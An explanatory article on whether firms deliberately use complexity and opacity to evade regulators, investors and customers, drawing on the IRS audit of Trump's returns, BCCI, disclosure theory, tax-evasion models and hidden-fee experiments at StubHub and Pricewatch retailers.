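# Deliberate complexity and opacity as a way to escape regulatory scrutiny

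## What counts as deliberate complexity, and how can intent be shown?

Deliberate complexity is complexity that a firm adds or keeps to make itself harder to understand. Critics have accused banks, energy traders, retailers and property groups of using it against customers, investors and overseers. Overseers are public bodies that must understand a firm to police it, such as securities regulators, bank supervisors and tax authorities. They can demand information that nobody else sees, but they can still fail to understand it.

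The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had this trouble with Donald Trump's tax returns during his first term as president. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Report on the Internal Revenue Service's Mandatory Audit Program* (2022), issued under a Democratic chairman, quotes the agency's internal memos. One personal return listed about 400 flow-through returns, or about 500 counting entities inside other entities. (A flow-through entity passes its profits and losses to its owners instead of paying income tax itself, so an agent checking an owner's return has to check the entity's too.) Although the IRS had the returns, one memo concluded that it was "not possible to obtain the resources available to examine all potential issues". The team had just grown from one agent to three, and Trump's representatives had raised concerns about the increase.

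The memos show that the agents could not cover the structure, but not why it had so many parts. Property businesses routinely put each building in its own company for ordinary legal reasons. The committee put much of the blame on the IRS, which had understaffed its programme for auditing presidents and let it go dormant. It also noted that the taxpayer's side had not supplied all the facts on some issues. It is therefore hard to say how much complexity, understaffing and missing information each contributed.

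### Withholding, burying and lying

Complexity here means the number of parts, conditions and links that someone must work through to understand a product, structure or document. Opacity means being hard to see into, either because a firm withholds information or because the information is too complex to follow. A company with one sealed contract, for example, is opaque but simple. In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) similarly defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" and traces it to two sources, secrecy and obfuscation.

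Withholding information is often legal. Langevoort (2025) describes a privilege of nondisclosure for firms under US securities law. It is limited by the half-truth doctrine, which bars a firm that does speak from omitting material facts if the omission makes its statements misleading.

Burying is different because the reader gets the information, but in a form that is impractical to read. In June 2010 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress had set up to examine the causes of the 2008 crisis, announced a subpoena against the bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel* (Ellis, 2010) reports that the bank had begun to produce five terabytes of documents, equivalent to 2.5 billion pages. The commission's chairman called this a deliberate effort "to run out the clock", and Goldman replied that it was committed to providing what the commission had requested.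 The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported two details that matter more than the page count: the files came without an index, and at least six other large banks had answered the commission's questions in detail.

The accusation is persuasive mainly because the other banks faced the same inquiry and managed to reply, but that does not prove it. The commission gave few details of what it wanted from Goldman, so outsiders could not check whether the bank had faced a broader request than its peers. The written notice also accused Goldman only of failing to comply in a timely manner.

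Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015) explains that, under the US "buried facts" doctrine, a disclosure is inadequate if a firm hides a fact in a voluminous document or scatters it in pieces that a reasonable investor would not put together. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) describes a Delaware case in which stockholders could supposedly have worked out what a financial adviser's affiliate stood to earn by taking 40 percent of $14.025 million. The court held that they should not have had to, and that such conflicts belong "in plain English in one place". Courts seldom invoke the doctrine, though, and do not always accept it. Wald (1986), in *Irving Kas, et al., Appellants v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc., et al*, rejected a complaint that a merger document had scattered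 two directors' conflicting roles over three pages. The roles were scattered because the document listed directors alphabetically. The judge added that securities law does not require "public psychoanalysis about the real motives" of directors. In such cases, the court considers whether a reader could have found the facts, without asking why the firm arranged the document as it did.

A lie is a false statement and doesn't need to be complex. Volkswagen's emissions software, which recognised an official test and cut the car's pollution only while the test ran, was plain deception.

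Real cases mix the methods, as the company in that 1986 lawsuit shows. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in 1991 amid enormous fraud, was behind the buyers of Financial General, though the suit did not concern this. A report to the US Senate, *The BCCI Affair*, concluded that BCCI's founder had conceived its structure "for the specific purpose of evading regulation or control by governments". The report's chapter on supervision, *The Regulators*, describes how the structure worked. BCCI had legal homes in Luxembourg, where it did no banking, and in Grand Cayman, which did not regulate the banks it licensed. It ran its business from London, where the Bank of England treated it as a foreign bank and therefore as another regulator's responsibility. BCCI also split its audits between two firms, and no supervisor saw the whole bank.

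BCCI got into Financial General through false assurances, however, rather than through its layers. The US Federal Reserve suspected BCCI's involvement but approved the takeover in 1981 because the buyers' side assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. Senate investigators found that the Federal Reserve would have refused without those assurances. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank supervisor, had also feared that BCCI was secretly trying to enter the country, and it too accepted assurances that its fears were unjustified. Complexity did keep supervisors from seeing BCCI's finances, but it does not explain the whole fraud.

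### Customers, investors and overseers

An advisory committee report published by the US securities regulator (SEC, 2008) noted that complexity in financial reporting had rarely been defined. It defined complexity as "the state of being difficult to understand and apply" and distinguished the difficulties faced by three groups: investors trying to see the substance of a transaction, companies trying to apply the accounting rules, and the people who audit, analyse and regulate the result. Complexity can harm a firm by making the rules too difficult for its own accountants to apply, which is some reason to doubt that anyone wanted it.

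Customers, investors and overseers are the groups that matter to the question of escaping scrutiny. Because of how they differ, evidence about one group does not apply to another.

Complexity that confuses one audience may not confuse another. A customer comparing phone contracts has a few minutes and can't make the seller explain anything. A fee that most shoppers miss may be obvious to a regulator who reads the whole contract. Professional investors have more time, and they can walk away or pay less when they can't follow an offer, so obscurity may cost the firm money. Overseers can compel answers but can't walk away. They have to cover every firm they are responsible for with a fixed staff, they often have to prove their case, and many work against a deadline. The IRS, for example, generally has three years from the filing of a return. It can run out of time to untangle a network of partnerships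 that no customer will ever see and that the owners fully understand.

An experiment on shoppers may therefore show that firms profit from confusion, and that some firms know it, but it doesn't by itself show that the same firms deliberately try to confuse the tax authority.

Pasquale asks whether financiers keep their affairs opaque on purpose, to avoid or confound regulation. If they do, firms are partly responsible for what regulators don't know, and that ignorance is a poor reason to leave them alone. Pasquale contrasts this possibility with the view of Alan Greenspan, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who held that modern markets are "unredeemably opaque" and that regulators can never get more than a glimpse inside them, which would leave little point in trying to regulate closely.

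### Innocent reasons for complexity

Most complexity in business probably has an ordinary explanation, and anyone claiming intent has to show why that explanation is not enough. Liability is the most common explanation for complicated ownership. A developer holds thirty buildings in thirty companies so that a lawsuit over one building cannot reach the others. Fear of lawsuits also makes documents longer. The SEC committee blamed it for "legalistic disclosures that are difficult to understand", which lawyers write to protect the company in court, not to inform or misinform anyone.

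Tailoring products to clients has a similar effect. When a bank designs a security around one pension fund's payment dates and appetite for risk, the contract is unlike any other, and an overseer has to read it from scratch. Working in many countries adds legal entities, because each country has its own licences, taxes and accounting rules. The rules themselves are also often complex. The committee complained of a "vast number" of standards and interpretations, special treatment for particular industries, and sharp thresholds at which the accounting switches from one result to another.

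Those thresholds can lead a company to add complexity on purpose. In the committee's example, a company uses an asset in return for a series of future payments, and it can keep the obligation off its balance sheet if it follows the detailed rules. The company may have added the complexity to get that accounting result rather than to confuse readers.

The committee separated unavoidable complexity, which comes from the underlying transaction, from avoidable complexity, which comes from elsewhere. Avoidable complexity isn't always deliberate, since bad rules and overcautious lawyers also produce it. A more useful test is whether the firm would still want the arrangement if every overseer could understand it without effort. The developer would keep the thirty companies. A firm would also keep a tax structure that works because the law allows it, but would have no reason to keep one that works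 only because no examiner has time to trace it to the end.

The definition includes complexity that a company keeps, which makes intent harder to show. A company that has bought forty rivals inherits their subsidiaries for innocent reasons. If its managers later decide not to simplify the structure because it discourages auditors, the complexity has become deliberate, but there may be no new contract or entity for an investigator to point to.

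Comparing a bank with its peers helps to discount innocent explanations for its complexity. Every international bank has entities in many countries, so the number of BCCI's entities proves little. But a Federal Reserve official testified in 1991 that BCCI, unlike virtually every other major international bank, had no home authority supervising the whole group. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, later took an approach that does not depend on motive. The BIS's *Parallel-owned banking structures* describes banks whose common ownership supervisors may be unable to trace, and states the Committee's presumption, dating from BCCI's failure, that such structures should not be permitted.

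### Four kinds of evidence of intent

Formal models can show that a firm would gain from being hard to understand, but this motive is not evidence that any particular firm acted on it. Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a firm did, and some are much stronger than others.

Internal documents, such as emails, board papers and instructions to advisers, are the strongest evidence of intent, along with testimony under oath. They can distinguish purposes that look identical from outside. If a memo recommends an extra company so that examiners will not connect two transactions, the firm cannot credibly claim that the company was meant to limit liability. But few people write such memos, and firms fight to keep their papers private. Accountancy Age's *Fresh claims over Barclays tax* reported that a court had made the Guardian newspaper take down internal documents of the British bank Barclays.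 The documents concerned alleged tax avoidance schemes so complex that the tax authority was said to be struggling to decipher them. That claim describes the schemes' effect and does not establish their purpose. Documents also come disproportionately from firms that failed or faced prosecution, such as the energy company Enron, so they can establish that deliberate complexity exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

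Another sign of intent is complexity that rises with the incentive to hide. For example, a firm's reports might grow harder to read in bad years, or its ownership chains might lengthen just after a tax authority gains new powers, while its business stays the same. Liability and client demand would not explain the timing. This evidence is strongest when the incentive changed for reasons outside the firm's control, because a merger or a new line of business can increase both complexity and the desire to hide something. It shows a tendency across many firms but seldom proves intent by a particular firm.

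Regulators often have to judge intent from looser evidence. Tax Journal quotes an April 2012 letter to Barclays from Adair Turner, who chaired the UK's Financial Services Authority. Turner wrote of "the cumulative impression created by a pattern of behaviour" in which the bank often seemed to seek advantage through complex structures. An experienced supervisor's impression deserves some weight. But Turner's letter contains no comparison of the bank's complexity under strong and weak incentives, and "advantage" could mean lower capital requirements that the bank would have sought openly.

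A measured drop in scrutiny is even weaker evidence of intent, although it is the most direct evidence of harm. It can show that complexity reduces scrutiny but not that anyone intended this, and the drop may have another cause. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), a report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that partnerships with at least $10 million in assets filed 140,577 returns for 2011 and 334,686 for 2023. Over the same period, the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

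Growth in filings explains only part of the drop in the examination rate. The 2011 rate works out to about 3,800 examined returns, and the same number for 2023 would have been about 1.1 percent of filings. The IRS has examined fewer than 335 so far. That number may rise somewhat, because the IRS can still open cases for 2023, but the rate had already fallen to 0.1 percent for 2019.

The figures can't show whether complexity caused the drop in scrutiny, because they sort partnerships by size and the IRS was short of staff throughout. TIGTA does describe large partnerships with many tiers and sometimes hundreds of thousands of partners, whose examinations can take years. But one episode suggests that the staff shortage also matters. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy, such as a closing balance that did not match the next year's opening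 one. It got no answer from 163 of them and rejected the answers of 182 more. It then decided not to open any examinations based on the replies, because it lacked resources and the time limit was approaching. The IRS had already found these discrepancies and still could not act on them. To attribute a drop in scrutiny to complexity, a study would have to compare complicated and simple partnerships of similar size under the same staff shortage. Trump's 400 flow-through returns raise the same difficulty, because the memos describe a structure too big for a very small team.

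The weakest evidence of intent is a correlation between complexity and bad outcomes, such as complicated products losing their buyers more money or complicated banks failing more often. Risky businesses tend to be complicated, so this correlation would exist even if every firm were candid. Hindsight makes it look stronger, because investigators examine the firms that collapse and not the equally complicated ones that survive. Pasquale reports that two former members of the US accounting standards board said, five years after the 2008 crisis, that they did not trust bank accounting. Their statement is good evidence that the accounts were opaque, but it has no bearing on whether the banks intended them to be.

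## Why would a firm gain from being hard to understand?

In the simplest economic account, a firm gains nothing by hiding information, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet. If ten sellers offer goods ranging in quality from 1 to 10 and all stay silent, buyers who can't tell the goods apart pay for the average quality, 5.5. The seller of the best good can charge more by proving its quality. The average among the other nine then falls to 5, which gives the next-best seller a reason to speak. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller is silent and buyers can infer from its silence that its good is the worst.

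Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that a salesman who holds several facts about a product does best by disclosing everything that matters, because the buyer treats whatever is missing as unfavourable. The model assumes that the salesman may withhold facts but can't misstate them, that reporting costs nothing, and that the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom suggests that such a model might also describe a regulated firm and its regulator.

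The argument depends on eight assumptions, which Dranove and Jin (2010) list in *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice*. Quality must run along a single, well-defined scale. Sellers must know their own quality fully, while buyers do not. Disclosure must be free, and sellers must not act strategically toward each other. Buyers must all be alike, value any improvement, know the range of qualities on offer, and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. If disclosure is costly, for example, only sellers above some threshold of quality will disclose. Forcing firms to disclose can also backfire, since a drug company that must publish every finding on side effects may run fewer studies.

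A firm can disclose everything and still leave its audience uninformed if the information is too complex to absorb. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only some of the facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to the buyer's limit. The buyer correctly infers that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported, but can't tell how much worse they are.

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested a related idea in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, either as a single number or as up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The other player guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In earlier experiments where senders could stay silent, repeated feedback had pushed them towards full disclosure, but here complexity persisted despite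 feedback. Senders increasingly reported numbers of 8 or more simply and numbers of 3 or less as long sums. For numbers in between, they used long sums about a third of the time.

Senders gained from using long sums because guessers overestimated low and middling numbers. When asked, guessers knew that senders used long sums to hide bad news, but they were overconfident in their own arithmetic. The later published version of *Complex Disclosure* gives a less certain explanation, in which guessers may have been naive about the senders' motives. Under either explanation, a trained examiner with a calculator would not make the same mistakes and is more likely to struggle with the time it takes to get the answer right.

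An overseer also can't always do what a sceptical buyer does and assume the worst. A tax authority that has to prove its case can't charge the highest possible tax on every return it can't understand. Unravelling therefore applies to an overseer only where the law lets it treat an unexplained arrangement as a bad one. Burden shifting is meant to allow this by requiring the firm to show that its arrangement is sound.

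### An overseer with too few hours

When the overseer has to find the fault on its own, the firm's decision resembles a gamble. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) models this gamble for a taxpayer deciding how much income to hide. The economist Matthew Rablen describes this approach as little more than an application of Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of law enforcement.

Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, restates the model. Let *t* be the tax rate, *p* the probability of detection, and *θ* the rate the taxpayer pays on hidden income if the authority finds it. Hiding some income pays whenever

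*t* > *pθ*

Evasion pays when the tax saved on a dollar of hidden income exceeds the penalty on that dollar multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays whenever that chance is below one half. The taxpayer's attitude to risk affects how much income it hides but not whether hiding some is worthwhile, so the condition is also useful for firms, which may care less about risk than people do.

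Allingham and Sandmo take the probability of detection as given. A model that includes complexity has to make that probability depend on the overseer's workload, as in this example with invented numbers. An overseer has 40,000 hours a year to police 1,000 firms and picks which ones to examine at random. A full examination always finds evasion and takes 100 hours, plus 20 for each layer of ownership. A firm that evades saves $1 million in tax but pays $4 million in tax and penalties if caught.

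| Layers in each firm | Hours per examination | Examinations a year | Chance of detection | Expected gain from evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 40% | −$600,000 |
| 2 | 140 | 286 | 29% | −$143,000 |
| 3 | 160 | 250 | 25% | $0 |
| 4 | 180 | 222 | 22% | $111,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 133 | 13% | $467,000 |

Evasion breaks even at three layers and becomes profitable at four, even though nobody has hidden a document or lied about the layers and the overseer works as hard as before. To make evasion only break even at four layers, the overseer would have to spend 5,000 more hours or charge the evaders it catches a total of 4.5 times the tax.

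In the table, every firm adds layers. If only one firm did, the number of examinations would barely change, and that firm's chance of selection would stay at 40 percent. It would pay for the layers and share the benefit with 999 other firms. Each firm would then have little reason to add complexity, even though it would help firms as a group.

That changes if the overseer stops every examination after a fixed time, say 100 hours. Suppose evasion is equally likely to be anywhere in a firm's structure. Fully examining a firm with four layers takes 180 hours, so the overseer sees only 56 percent of it. The firm's chance of detection is 56 percent of 40 percent, or 22 percent. This is the same as in the table, but now the firm's own layers alone produce the benefit. Time limits on audits, such as the one the IRS works under, may therefore matter more to a firm considering complexity than the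 overseer's total workload.

The overseer could respond by examining complicated firms first. If 200 firms have four layers and the other 800 have none, it can examine all 200 in full for 36,000 hours, so having layers now works against a firm. But that leaves only 4,000 hours for the 800 simple firms, enough to examine 40 of them. A simple firm's chance of detection falls to 5 percent, and evasion becomes profitable for it. Targeting works best when complicated firms are few, or when the overseer can keep its targets unpredictable.

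Several of Sandmo's qualifications affect how far the example applies. The model assumes that every evader who is discovered is convicted. If half of the invented overseer's cases failed in court and those firms paid nothing, a firm with no layers would have only a 20 percent chance of being penalized, and evasion would pay even without complexity. Detection is nearly certain where someone else reports the income, as employers do with wages, so layers help most where the overseer depends on the firm's own account. Sandmo adds that people may overestimate the risk of detection, or comply out of conscience or fear of disgrace. Large firms with tax advisers probably estimate the risk better, but they still have reputations to lose.

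The model covers evasion, which is illegal. Sandmo points out that a firm using a legal loophole has to report its transactions openly to claim the benefit. Such a firm therefore has less use for layers that only tire out an examiner.

Layers also help a firm most when the overseer would otherwise deter it. The IRS now examines so few large partnerships that, if random examination were the only risk, a simple partnership could already evade tax profitably, and extra layers would add almost nothing to its expected gain.

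### When good products are complicated too

In the inspection example, only a firm with something to hide wants the extra layers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) shows that a firm with nothing to hide may also want to make its products complex, even when buyers are fully rational.

In their model, a seller privately decides whether to make a good or a bad product, and whether to make it simpler or more complex. The buyer wants only a good product. The seller earns more from selling a bad one, perhaps because it is cheaper to make, but earns nothing if the buyer refuses. The buyer can see how complex the product is but not whether the seller made it that way. The buyer then studies the product and judges whether it is good. The chance of a wrong judgment rises with complexity from zero to one half, which is no better than a coin toss.

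Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a buyer is 90 percent confident that a product is good and will buy it if that confidence is at least 50 percent. If the chance of error is 5 percent, an unfavourable verdict lowers the buyer's confidence to 32 percent, and the buyer refuses. If the chance of error is 20 percent, the same verdict lowers it only to 69 percent, and the buyer still buys. The seller of a good product loses 5 percent of sales to mistaken verdicts when the product is simple and none when it is complex. Even an honest seller prefers complexity when the buyer already trusts the product, because a verdict can only prevent a sale that would otherwise happen.

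The incentive reverses when the buyer is suspicious. Suppose the buyer starts out only 10 percent confident that the product is good. If the chance of error is 5 percent, a favourable verdict raises that confidence to 68 percent and the buyer purchases. If the chance of error is 20 percent, a favourable verdict raises it only to 31 percent, and the buyer refuses whatever the verdict. The seller of a bad product therefore prefers to keep it simple, because it can then still make a sale if the verdict is mistaken.

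Between these extremes, sellers of good products simplify and sellers of bad ones add complexity, so complexity is a warning to buyers. The opposite pattern can't last in the model, so a complicated product is never better on average than a simple one in the same market, though it may be just as good.

Buyers' trust also has to match what sellers actually do. If buyers accepted everything, sellers would make only bad products, and if buyers were very suspicious, good products would pay better. The market settles on a mixture, and Asriyan and colleagues work out how the mixture changes:

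- When demand rises, or buyers' alternatives get worse, products become more complex and worse.
- When competition between sellers increases, products become simpler and better.
- When sellers' interests come close enough to buyers' interests, products become more complex and better.

Complexity therefore goes with low quality when strong demand or weak competition causes it, but not when buyers have good reason to trust sellers. The result on competition contradicts many models of shrouded prices, in which competition leads firms to confuse buyers more. These results depend on buyers being unable to judge even a simple product perfectly. If simplifying a product revealed its quality for certain, sellers would make only good, simple products, much as in the unravelling argument.

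Asriyan and colleagues apply the model to investors buying financial products and voters judging policies. An overseer usually can't turn to a rival firm, so the result on competition has no obvious counterpart. The effect of the starting point carries over best. A tax authority that accepts a return unless it finds a fault is like the trusting buyer, and even an honest firm may prefer that the authority understand a complicated return poorly. A licensing body that refuses an application unless persuaded is like the suspicious buyer, and applicants gain from being easy to follow. Proving this for overseers would require a model that also includes penalties, compulsory questions and the overseer's choice of how hard to look.

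Some models describe situations closer to an overseer's. Jin and colleagues summarise one by Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in which sellers face a certifier, such as a bond-rating agency, and even good sellers may complicate what they submit. *The Tragedy of Complexity* (Oehmke and Zawadowski, 2025) describes a model by Hakenes and Schnabel (2014) in which sophisticated banks win over a regulator with arguments that it doesn't fully understand. These banks seek the regulator's attention and benefit from its limited expertise, unlike the firm in the inspection example, which benefits from the overseer's limited time.

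### Why more attention can bring more complexity

Oehmke and Zawadowski study complexity that isn't meant to conceal anything. In their model, complexity adds value, such as through extra features or a closer fit to the buyer's needs. But a product that is twice as complex takes twice as long to understand equally well. The buyer divides a fixed amount of time among several products, and each seller receives a share of the value of its own product.

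A buyer who spends more time on a product gets more value from it, so each seller sets complexity partly to attract more of the buyer's time. The seller ignores that this leaves less time for other products. In an example from an earlier draft by Oehmke and Zawadowski (2019), an insurer may offer a more customised health policy without considering that the customer will have less time to understand a pension plan. Oehmke and Zawadowski compare attention to a common pasture that every farmer overgrazes, which is why their title includes the word "tragedy".

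Unlike overgrazing, this tragedy of the commons can produce either too much complexity or too little. Buyers spend the most time on moderately complex products, because they grasp very simple ones at once and give up on very complex ones. Sellers therefore make products too complex if buyers would otherwise understand them well, and too simple if buyers would otherwise understand them poorly.

Oehmke and Zawadowski describe a "complexity paradox", in which a greater capacity to process information can make excessive complexity more likely. Once buyers have more than a certain amount of attention to give, products are more complex than would be best for buyers and sellers together. Sellers compete for attention by simplifying too much when buyers have little time and understand products poorly, and by adding complications when buyers have plenty of time and understand them well. Oehmke and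 Zawadowski prove this for the case where products are identical, their value follows a particular formula, and the benefit from understanding them is not too large.

"Excessive" here means above the social optimum, and the excess can be small. Oehmke and Zawadowski illustrate the paradox with two products, on a scale where unlimited attention would lead to a complexity of 1. Solving the model with their values gives the following results:

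| Buyer's total attention | Complexity sellers choose | Socially best complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Complexity becomes excessive once attention passes about 1.7, but the excess is under 2 percent at both larger amounts of attention in the table. The buyer's understanding of each product, measured as time divided by complexity, rises about ninefold from the first row to the last. So the paradox doesn't mean that better-equipped buyers end up more confused.

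The model also doesn't apply directly to a firm under investigation, because its sellers want attention, whereas a firm that hopes to escape scrutiny wants to avoid it. In Oehmke and Zawadowski's own example from regulation, the regulators take the sellers' role. Several regulators write rules that compete for a bank's time, each ignoring the burden of the others' rules, and the rules become too complex. Oehmke and Zawadowski also suggest that a buyer commit to a fixed amount of time for each product, so that sellers can't attract more time by changing its complexity. This remedy would backfire for an overseer, because in the inspection example a fixed 100 hours per examination was what made layers worthwhile for a single firm.

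A similar paradox can arise for overseers, though for a different reason, when longer examinations lead a firm to make its structure more complex. Suppose the invented overseer again gives 400 examinations 100 hours each, and each layer costs a firm $10,000 to set up. An evading firm then does best with 23 layers, which reduce its chance of detection to about 7 percent. If the overseer doubles its hours to 200 per examination, the firm's best choice becomes 35 layers, and the chance of detection rises only to 10 percent. The firm's expected gain falls from about $484,000 to $250,000, but it still evades, with about 50 percent more layers than before.

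The overseer can deter evasion only if it can spend about 345 hours on each examination. Above that threshold, no number of layers makes evasion profitable, and the firm does best to drop them all and pay its tax. The threshold depends on how much a layer costs to produce and how much work it takes to check, both of which AI could change. If each layer cost $5,000 instead of $10,000, the overseer would need about 656 hours per examination.

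## Do sellers make products and prices confusing on purpose?

Shoppers often choose a product after seeing only part of its price. Shrouding means hiding or playing down the rest, such as a fee that appears only at checkout. If all buyers were rational, they would assume that a hidden price was a high one, and this would push sellers to reveal it, a process called unravelling. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why shrouding can still survive, even when sellers compete and can advertise for free.

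Printers were one of their main examples. Over a printer's life, the patented ink cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer, yet only 3 percent of owners in a survey they cite claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer, though the company could have moved it to that page for almost nothing.

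### Why rivals don't expose the trick

The model has two kinds of buyers. Myopic buyers compare printers by price alone and don't think about ink until they need it. Sophisticated buyers expect the ink to be expensive and use less of it, for example by printing in draft mode or doing large jobs elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a printer costs $100 to make and the ink costs nothing. Half of all buyers are myopic and will pay up to $60 for a lifetime's ink. The other half are sophisticated and can avoid buying the ink, at an inconvenience equivalent to $20. Competition drives profits to zero, so firms sell the printer for $70 and recover the other $30 per printer, on average, from the half of customers who buy ink for $60.

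An honest rival now offers the printer for $100 with free ink, and tells everyone what the other firms charge for theirs.

| Buyer | Total cost at a shrouding firm | Total cost at the honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unaware of the ink price | $130 (expects $70) | $100 |
| Myopic, after hearing the rival's advertisement | $90 | $100 |
| Sophisticated | $90 | $100 |

The advertisement teaches myopic buyers about the ink but doesn't win their business. Once they know, they can buy the $70 printer and put up with $20 of inconvenience, for a total of $90, which is better than paying the rival $100. The shrouding firm has no reason to educate them either, since each buyer who learns about the ink then pays only $70 for a $100 printer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

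The result depends on how many buyers are myopic. If only a fifth were, ink would bring in less money and the printer would have to sell for $88. A sophisticated buyer's total cost would then be $108, including the $20 cost of avoiding the ink, and the honest rival would win. In general, shrouding can last when the myopic share of buyers exceeds the cost of avoiding the add-on divided by the add-on's highest possible price. Here that threshold is $20/$60, or one third.

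Buyers may also learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees.

### Computer parts and concert tickets

In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that listed sellers from cheapest to most expensive. At first, Pricewatch ranked them by item price alone. It became common for shops to list a memory module at $1 and reveal a $40 "shipping and handling" fee at checkout. This split makes little sense except as a way to reach the top of the list.

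Pricewatch responded by requiring every shop to offer standard shipping for no more than $11 and by adding a column for shipping charges. Many shops set their fee at $11, but some left the column blank or gave a range, and one told customers that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later began ranking shops by price including shipping. That appeared to work, at least for customers willing to accept the slowest delivery.

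Ellison and Ellison collected hourly prices for a year from May 2000 and obtained sales and cost records from a firm that ran two of the shops. For the cheapest version of one common memory module, a 1 percent price rise cut sales by about 25 percent, and falling from first to seventh place on the list cut them by 83 percent. A simple pricing rule would predict markups of 3 to 6 percent when customers are that sensitive to price, but the firm's average markup on memory was about 12 percent.

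The shops used the cheap module to attract customers, then tried to sell them a better one at a higher markup. One retailer's order page came with several upgrades already ticked, so customers had to read through the options and untick any they didn't want. The lowest prices drew people who refused to upgrade, which made further cuts to the advertised price less attractive. When one of the firm's sites ranked first for larger modules, 63 percent of the units it sold were the low-quality version, compared with 35 percent when it ranked tenth.

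Ellison and Ellison had the impression that many of the sites were "intentionally confusing". They mention product comparisons that listed a technical property called CAS latency without explaining it. This is weak evidence of intent, since a small shop might write a bad web page by accident. Stronger evidence comes from the firm that supplied the data, which sometimes sent better modules to people who had ordered the worst ones, without telling them. It did this when the better modules cost only slightly more at wholesale, because it wanted to avoid the trouble of returns. At those times the low-quality version saved the firm nothing and seems to have served mainly as bait.

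StubHub, an event ticket resale website, ran an experiment on its customers that measures more cleanly how much a seller gains by hiding a fee. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results. The site had shown prices with all fees included since January 2014. For part of August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its US visitors to see ticket prices without the fee, which was about 15 percent, until they reached the checkout. Several million people took part.

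Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21 percent more over ten days and were 14.1 percent more likely to buy a ticket. At least 28 percent of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive seats. Visitors who saw the fee late were 19 percent more likely than the other group to select a ticket but 45 percent less likely to complete the purchase at the final step, because the fee surprised many of them. Enough of them still bought tickets to make the late fee profitable. Experience protected people only partly, since the late fee still raised revenue by 15 percent among those who had visited the site at least ten times.

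StubHub then showed fees late across the whole site. Few cases offer better evidence of intent, because the company had already measured how much more its customers spent when it hid the fee. The printer model doesn't explain this choice, since even a savvy buyer can't avoid StubHub's fee. Showing the fee late was profitable because people misjudged the price. Buyers who had already counted the fee would have spent no more. StubHub may also have had a defensive motive. Ticketmaster and other sellers showed fees late too, so a site that included them in its initial prices probably looked more expensive than it was.

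Hiding a charge doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues of over 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began a purchase when the surcharge was hidden, but more also gave up at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. An earlier StubHub trial, in 2012, supports the later one. It varied how the fee was displayed across 99 soccer matches, and people were about 12 percent less likely to buy when the site included the fee from the start, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

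A US federal rule now forbids what StubHub did. The Federal Trade Commission's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees took effect on May 12, 2025. It covers tickets for live events, including resold ones, and short-term lodging such as hotel rooms. A business that shows a price for either must show the total, including every mandatory fee it can calculate in advance. It may leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras at first, but must disclose them before asking for payment. The rule doesn't limit how high a fee can be. The Commission's 2023 proposal would have covered most of the economy, but the final rule leaves out printers, bank accounts and computer parts.

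Other authorities had acted earlier. Canada banned ticket fees that are revealed late in the purchase, and its Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million in June 2019 for misleading consumers with them, according to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021). The attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and other tactics, according to Deceptive Design, a website that catalogues manipulative interfaces.

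### Do competition and wary buyers remove the confusion?

Researchers who study real shops can rarely see what the same market would look like without the confusing prices. In *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, Fehr and Wu (2025) created both kinds of market in a laboratory. In each market, six sellers competed over 20 rounds. Each seller set a visible headline price for a basic product and could add extra features, but buyers had to spend time, which cost them money, to learn the value and price of each extra. In some markets the extras were worth more to buyers than they cost to produce, while in others they added no value and only split the same price into more parts. A control group of buyers saw the overall value of every product at once.

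In the control markets, prices fell to cost within a few rounds. Where the extras were useful, sellers kept about a third of the gains that buyers would have received if prices had equaled cost, and were still doing so at the end. Where the extras were useless, half the markets stayed complicated and were about as profitable for sellers as the markets with useful extras. The other half gradually moved to simple products, until buyers received nearly all the gains.

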